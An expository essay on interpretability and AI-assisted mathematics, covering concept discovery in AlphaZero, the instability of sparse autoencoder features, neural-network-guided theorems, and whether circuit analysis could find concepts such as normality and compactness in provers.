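Suppose there are three neurons and the minimum gap is 1. The preferred line exceeds the worse one by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 3) after two. The best vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. The third neuron has the largest single difference, but it doesn't help after the first move.

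For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also add comparisons with worse lines that branch off later, to reduce noise.

The researchers first tested the method on human concepts. The inequalities held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the Stockfish engine. Adding the vector for a strategic theme to the activations could also improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme, which is causal evidence for the human concepts only.

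A new vector is much less certain to mean anything. The main layer studied has 16,384 activations, and in so many dimensions some vector will nearly always satisfy a few dozen inequalities, even if it is unrelated to how AlphaZero chose its moves. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a concept therefore has to come from the tests that follow.

### Teaching another network

For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates the preferred continuation from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained this student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

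Any good chess lesson might help a weak student, so a control group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's positions than those taught the concept. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. From each set of activations, they calculated a list of basis vectors, $u_i^{\mathrm{AZ}}$ and $u_i^{\mathrm{human}}$, and compared how well the first $k$ of each could reconstruct the concept:

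$$\min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^{\mathrm{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^{\mathrm{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score is a weak test of whether an idea is new to people. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the score measures whether a direction is more typical of positions in AlphaZero's games than of positions in human games. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get the chance to use could therefore score as novel.

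### Four grandmasters

In the final test, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This table shows the paper's percentages as counts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
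| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, raising their combined score from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth gained only one puzzle, and the study had no control group. The student networks had shown how much can be learned from random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, which Kramnik already knew well as a co-author of the 2021 study. Schut and colleagues also warn that the puzzles varied in difficulty. But the scoring may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one.

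One puzzle illustrates the kind of concept the method finds. AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, inviting Black to drive the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreats it. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes up for the detour's apparent loss of time and, in one line, makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness this way isn't new, but that the plan it allows may be. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

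A "new" concept here may be a new combination of known ideas, or a known idea in an unexpected place. The method shows examples and relies on the grandmasters to generalise from them, rather than producing a definition. Schut and colleagues list further limits: they searched only for sparse, linear vectors, they looked for one concept per plan although a plan may have several, and the grandmasters had limited time.

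### Later work on games

I know of no larger repetition of the grandmaster study.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only positions from standard chess. It studies a different network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. A concept extracted from standard positions may therefore depend more on the familiar patterns in those positions than its examples suggest.

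Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for concepts that can be put into words. They score an explanation of a move by how well the motifs it describes generalise to new positions. Language models did poorly when asked for explanations directly, often commenting on superficial features of the board. The BinProp method, which looks for properties present in one continuation but not in the other, nearly tripled their average score. Its contrast between continuations resembles the one in the AlphaZero study, but it produces a description that a person can read and test. This requires that a language model be able to express the concept.

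People can also learn from a system's games without looking inside it. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences during training, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study and use. To be worth using, a method that inspects the network should find something that players wouldn't learn from the games alone. The grandmaster study didn't test whether its method does this.

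### Sparse autoencoders and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder produces a large dictionary of features without labels, so it seems well suited to finding concepts that people did not supply. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this is its main strength and note that the best-known negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept beforehand. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the model's own activations. This isn't surprising, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations.

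The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept. Researchers used an autoencoder to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model. The researchers also cite the two pathways Claude uses to add 36 and 59, which would have been hard to guess in advance.

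Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, even if it is as familiar as surprise in a headline. Being new to grandmasters is a much stricter requirement. The usual way of naming features also makes that requirement hard to meet, because a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they share. If a feature represented an idea that nobody had formulated, the description would probably be vague or wrong.

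A more serious objection is that the dictionary changes between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

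Part of this disagreement may come from comparing features one at a time. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, counts two features as a pair if the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.7. Suppose one autoencoder has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets is larger than 2/3, so they have no features in common by this standard, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

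*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this happens in practice. The features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflected subspaces that did reappear. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar split in networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of where the causal effects were concentrated stayed stable across networks.

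A single feature from a single run is therefore poor evidence of a concept. Peng and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that researchers can test a concept directly once an autoencoder has suggested it. For example, they can test whether surprising headlines get more clicks without relying on the autoencoder. In mathematics, the equivalent test is to state a conjecture and try to prove it.

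### From a trained network to a theorem

Mathematicians have done this at least a few times. The best-known case is *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), by Davies, Veličković and colleagues. It concerns knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot by a whole number called its signature, or by the geometry of the space around it, such as that space's volume. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it did far better than chance, which suggested an unknown connection between the two.

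They then measured how sensitive the network was to each input. Three quantities stood out, all describing two translations, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, in the geometry near the knot. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, equal to the real part of $\lambda/\mu$, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. They found counterexamples to this first version, but proved a corrected one:

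$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, $c$ is a constant, and $\mathrm{inj}$ is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space has a very short closed path.

The inspection was shallow by the standards of circuit analysis. It showed which inputs mattered, and people supplied the ratio, the conjecture and the proof. They did not need to know how the network computed the signature or whether it represented the slope.

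The discovery of "murmurations" in number theory is a looser example. He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov (2022) were following up on simple classifiers that predicted the rank of an elliptic curve (a measure of how many rational solutions its equation has) from counts of its solutions modulo different primes. When they averaged these counts over many curves of the same rank, they saw an unexpected wave-like pattern. Nina Zubrilina later proved a formula for a similar pattern in modular forms, which are closely related to elliptic curves.

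Research on small networks has also produced a little mathematics. Wu and colleagues' theorem about groups, which describes the functions that are both constant on cosets and built from one irreducible representation, came from examining a network's weights. But the mathematics was already well developed, and the network had learned an operation that people fully understand.

### What a proof assistant could add

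The AlphaZero study scores both the student network and the grandmasters by whether they choose the same continuation as AlphaZero. For mathematical proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean could provide an independent check.

Proof search also produces better and worse continuations, so one could look for a sparse vector that separates a prover's activations on a finished proof from those on abandoned branches. Lean would verify the finished proof. Some abandoned branches might have succeeded with more time, which makes them less reliable as negative examples. To address this, one could keep only the branches that reached a goal Lean can show to be false.

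For the teaching test, one could train one weaker prover on proofs that exemplify the vector and another on random proofs, then compare how many unseen theorems each proves. Any valid proof would count, whereas grandmasters got no credit for a different but equally good move.

Lean would help less with novelty. It can check whether a particular lemma in its library already proves a statement, but not whether mathematicians know the idea in another form. It also can't check a vector, so someone would first have to turn it into a definition or a lemma. The chess study avoided this step by letting grandmasters learn from examples. Researchers could then prove the lemma, add it to the library, and test whether provers solve more problems or find shorter proofs.

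### Proofs without the network

All of this requires access to the network's activations, which outsiders don't have for the system with the most striking recent results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. In September, OpenAI had described the model as significantly more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the families but, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, didn't publish the prompts.

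The model was still not public in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outsiders can check the proofs, but without access to the model they can't probe the network, swap its activations or train an autoencoder on them.

Mathematicians could still study the manuscripts as Go players study AlphaGo Zero's games, by looking for constructions that recur in unrelated proofs. Poor writing makes this harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

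The proofs also vary in reliability. According to Infobae, only about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

A formal proof may not match the written argument it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of the same model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. If so, someone who looks for the model's ideas in the paper could be studying a different argument from the one Lean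 checked.

The collection OpenAI published also contains only successes, whereas the AlphaZero method compares good continuations with worse ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to release the thousands of problems the model couldn't solve. A list of those problems would at least show where the model's methods fail, though not what the network represents when they do.

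## Which conditions made arithmetic circuits findable, and which hold for proofs

Most concepts in proofs already have names and precise definitions, so researchers know what to look for, but the methods that worked on addition may not find them. Five conditions helped in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*: the researchers could list every input, a candidate algorithm specified the intermediate values, a Fourier transform made the structure sparse, each answer was a single token, and the hypothesis predicted the effect of every ablation.

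The table compares addition with two concepts from proofs: normality, a property of subgroups, and compactness, a property of sets in analysis.

| Condition | Addition modulo 113 | Normality | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One can list every case | Yes | Within one finite group | No |
| Known intermediate values | Yes, for a given algorithm | Several definitions, with different steps | Several, some valid only in certain spaces |
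| A basis that makes the structure sparse | Waves | Irreducible representations, in networks that multiply group elements | None known |
| Short answers | One token | One token for yes or no, many for a proof | One token for yes or no, many for a proof |
| Predictable interventions | Yes | Yes | Where a proof settles the answer |

Nanda and colleagues also chose a network that was easy to analyze. It had a single layer and didn't rescale the residual stream. The skip connection around the MLP hardly mattered, so they could trace answers directly from the neurons to the logits. They caution that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

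### The 30 subgroups of S4

A subgroup $H$ of a group $G$ is normal if $ghg^{-1}$ is in $H$ for every $h$ in $H$ and every $g$ in $G$. In $S_4$, the group of 24 permutations of four cards, $ghg^{-1}$ is $h$ with the cards renamed by $g$. So a subgroup of $S_4$ is normal if renaming the cards in any of its permutations always gives a permutation in the subgroup.

Two four-element subgroups illustrate the difference. $V$ contains the permutation that changes nothing and the three that swap two pairs of cards at once. Renaming the cards turns every double swap into a double swap, so $V$ is normal. $W$ contains "swap A and B", "swap C and D", both swaps together, and no change. Exchanging the names B and C turns "swap A and B" into "swap A and C", which isn't in $W$, so $W$ isn't normal.

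| Size | Subgroups of $S_4$ | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 |

A probe that always answers "not normal" gets 26 of the 30 right. A rule that answers "normal" only for sizes 1, 12 and 24 gets 29 right, missing only $V$, so a probe could be 97% accurate by detecting only size.

The size rule works partly because the one-element subgroup, the whole group and any subgroup with half the elements are normal in every group. It does badly on other groups, such as addition modulo 24, which also has 24 elements. All eight subgroups there are normal because the order of addition doesn't matter, but the rule gets only three of them right.

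Published classifiers of groups face the same problem. A group with more than one element is simple if its only normal subgroups are the one-element subgroup and the group itself. *Learning Algebraic Structures* (2019) describes a model that learned to recognise simple groups from their multiplication tables. Only 20 of the 602 groups with up to 70 elements are simple, so the researchers added reshuffled tables of the simple ones. He, Jejjala and colleagues report in *Learning to be Simple* (2023) that the two classes were then equal in size and that accuracy reached 99%.

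But 19 of the 20 simple groups have a prime number of elements, and the other has 60. Only 12 of the non-simple groups have any of these sizes, so a rule based on size alone would also score about 99% if every group in a class contributed the same number of tables. Size was easy to detect because the researchers padded the smaller tables with zeros.

He, Jejjala and colleagues then trained their own classifier on groups of permutations. In one experiment it received only the size of each group and the orders of its elements (how many times an element must be repeated to get back to the start), and it was again about 99% accurate. Among the subgroups of $S_5$, size alone would be enough to identify the simple ones, because they are exactly those with 2, 3, 5 or 60 elements.

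*Graph Neural Networks for Predicting Solvability of Finite Groups* (Weissblat, 2026) uses a better score, balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a constant answer gets only 50%. Solvable groups can be built up in stages from commutative groups. The network perfectly separated solvable from non-solvable groups in its test set, and correctly classified every group in a family it had never seen. Even by this score, though, the size rule would get 87.5% on the subgroups of $S_4$. Solvability needs a similar control for size, since every group with fewer than 60 elements is solvable.

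### Separating normality from size

To rule out size, a researcher could use pairs of subgroups that match in size but differ in normality. For example, the subgroup {0, 8, 16} of addition modulo 24 is normal, but the subgroup of $S_4$ formed by the three permutations that rotate cards A, B and C is not. Both subgroups have three elements and the same multiplication table, and both surrounding groups have 24 elements.

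A probe could still tell these two apart by whether the surrounding group is commutative. $V$ and $W$ remove that shortcut, because both are subgroups of $S_4$. But a probe could still distinguish them by whether they contain odd permutations, since $W$ does and $V$ doesn't. A good dataset would therefore combine many kinds of pairs, and keep all subgroups of a given group together in either the training set or the test set.

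Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* They trained MLPs and transformers to combine elements of various groups, then trained linear probes on the networks' activations to detect whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup. As a control, they trained probes for random sets of the same size. The probes generally did much better on real subgroups, especially in later layers, so size can't explain the result.

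But all the subgroups they list for this test are normal, so the experiment can't show whether networks distinguish normal subgroups from others. In $S_5$ they used the subgroup of even permutations. A probe can recognise these from their parity, which Stander and colleagues found that such networks compute. Results also varied between runs. Transformers that learned $S_5$ within 20 to 50 epochs showed no trace of this subgroup, while those that took more than 100 epochs did.

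Kvinge and colleagues found no evidence that networks treat the identity element specially, but one of their tests was almost impossible to pass. They removed an element $g$ from all training inputs and then asked for the product of $g$ and the identity. Each element had its own arbitrary input code, so nothing in training linked the code for $g$ to the output for $g$.

If a probe for normality passed all these controls, an intervention could test whether a language model uses what the probe reads. One prompt could describe $W$ and ask whether $ghg^{-1}$ must belong to it. The correct answer is no. Copying in the contents of the supposed normality subspace from a prompt about the 12 even permutations should change the answer to yes. The answer to "Do the cosets form a group?" should also change to yes, because they do exactly when the subgroup is normal. The model should still give the subgroup's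 size as 4, not 12.

### When nobody can list the instances

A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. (A set of numbers is open if it contains a small interval around each of its points.) The interval from 0 to 1 is compact with its endpoints but not without them. The open intervals from 1/2 to 1, 1/3 to 1, 1/4 to 1 and so on cover the interval without endpoints, but any finite number of them miss some points near 0.

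There are infinitely many compact sets, even on the number line, and most have no finite description. Researchers would have to test a model on a sample, and the model's score would depend on how they chose the sample. The labels would also be harder to get. A program can check whether a subgroup of a finite group is normal, but no program can decide compactness for every description of a set. Lean can check a proof that a set is or isn't compact, but a dataset of such proofs would favour sets whose proofs are easy to find.

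The shortcuts are also harder to spot. On the number line and in ordinary space, a set is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded, so a probe for "closed and bounded" would be right about nearly every textbook example. It would fail in spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where the closed unit ball contains the points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. These points are all $\sqrt2$ apart, so no subsequence of them converges and the ball isn't compact. A unit ball in three dimensions and one in infinitely many make a matched pair, like the two three-element subgroups.

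Interventions can still work without a complete list. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set always reaches a maximum, but $f(x) = x$ has none on the open interval $(0, 1)$. If a researcher makes a prover treat this interval as compact, the prover should try to apply the theorem about maxima, and Lean should reject the attempt. The prover should also wrongly conclude that every continuous function on the interval is bounded. If the intervention produces only one of these errors, it probably didn't change a general representation of compactness.

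With proofs, we lose the check that an explanation covers every case. Wu and colleagues could avoid checking every pair in $S_5$ because the group's symmetry gave all pairs the same margin in their idealised network, but nobody has an equivalent argument for compactness.

### The case for extending the methods

A circuit that researchers find in a simple task might also matter in a harder one, because networks can reuse mechanisms. Llama, for example, adds months with its circuit for ordinary sums. Kvinge and colleagues similarly argue that small networks trained on one mathematical task may contain structure that would interest mathematicians for other reasons. They concede that they knew in advance which structures to look for, and that finding unknown ones is the main difficulty.

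The mathematician Lionel Levine argues for using representation theory in *Math for AI Safety* (13 September 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians to work on AI safety. He calls algebra a cleaner setting for studying learned concepts than behaviour such as refusing a request. He cites a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose output doesn't change when a group operation shifts their input. Under certain conditions, the weights of each neuron must form an irreducible representation, and one can sometimes recover the group's whole multiplication table from the weights.

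$S_4$ shows how this could connect a circuit to a concept. The elements that a representation maps to the identity matrix always form a normal subgroup. $S_4$ has five irreducible representations, and the subgroups they give in this way are exactly its four normal subgroups. For example, the two-dimensional representation describes how permutations rearrange the three ways to divide four cards into two pairs. The elements of $V$ leave all three divisions unchanged, so it maps them to the identity matrix.

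If a network trained on $S_4$ has neurons for this representation, their activations shouldn't change when an element of $V$ is applied to an input, which can be tested. A network with this property would treat $V$ differently from $W$, but it wouldn't necessarily represent the general concept of normality or use it to draw conclusions.

Levine's open problem MAIS-05 is to find the probability that a network learns each possible set of irreducible representations of a given finite group. The network has one hidden layer and is trained from random starting weights with weight decay. For $S_4$, the trivial representation can't help because it is the same for every element. The other four have dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 3. A network needs at least one of the three-dimensional ones, because the others are the same for permutations that differ by an element of $V$. That leaves 12 of the 16 combinations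 of the four nontrivial representations.

The third argument is that formal libraries can supply exact labels. Lean's library Mathlib defines both normal subgroups and compact sets, and Olejniczak and colleagues have shown that researchers can certify restatements of a theorem in bulk. These tools would help researchers run an experiment, but they aren't evidence that it would succeed.

### The case against, and the replies

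Several incompatible circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

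Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict and control a network. Researchers who want one could require it to pass several tests and to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. XOR has only four input pairs, which rule out few explanations. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to four gates. Modular addition provides thousands of inputs and many intermediate values, yet researchers still disagree about whether one published network uses the Clock algorithm.

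*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, using only settings from published code, and translated each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements disagreed for 73.2% of pairs of settings. Even with circuit size held fixed and left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about which layers the circuit was mainly in.

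These circuits did carry some information, since random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often. Mahale tested only one model and one task. The statements concern where a computation happens rather than which algorithm it uses. Researchers can test a specific algorithm more directly, but nobody has proposed one for most steps in a proof.

Another objection is that models may rely on many narrow rules instead of a concept, as Nikankin and colleagues argue for arithmetic. The size rule for normality is one such rule. Matched pairs would reveal it, but a model could have dozens of others. A prover also may not need the general concept if its rules cover the theorems it is usually given.

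Concepts may also overlap in a network's activations. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles. Levine gives the example of five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are each active with strength 1, measuring along one direction gives 1.31, because the other contributes 0.31.

Classical theorems give conditions for recovering such directions from data, but they assume that features don't tend to occur together. Mathematical concepts often do, as when texts that mention normal subgroups also mention quotient groups (the groups formed by their cosets), so a sparse autoencoder might merge the two into one feature. MAIS-03 concerns when an autoencoder recovers the true directions despite such correlations. MAIS-04 concerns how much accuracy a small model must lose if training limits the overlap between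 its features, a limit that could make the features easier to find.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is the most formal critique, and it concerns auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of the 20 unchanged in the worst layer. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two remained. Autoencoders and transcoders for other models were usually more stable, but the most active features changed considerably in all of them.

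Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far an auxiliary network can depart from the original model. For each word, they took all its synonyms and every point between them in the embedding space, then used a verification program to bound the largest error over this infinite set of inputs. The errors were substantial and grew in later layers. Training an autoencoder to reduce them lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that a feature would survive for only two or three of the top 20.

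Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. The critique applies to the graph of how Claude adds 36 and 59, which depends on a transcoder, but not to circuits that researchers find in the model's own weights and activations, such as the one for modular addition or Llama's 28 neurons. Ladner and Althoff argue that methods without substitutes like transcoders don't yet scale to the largest models.

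Replacing words with synonyms is also a poor test in mathematics, because an "ordinary subgroup" isn't a normal subgroup. Restatements certified as equivalent would be a fairer test, because a change in the theorem's meaning couldn't then explain a change in a feature for normality.
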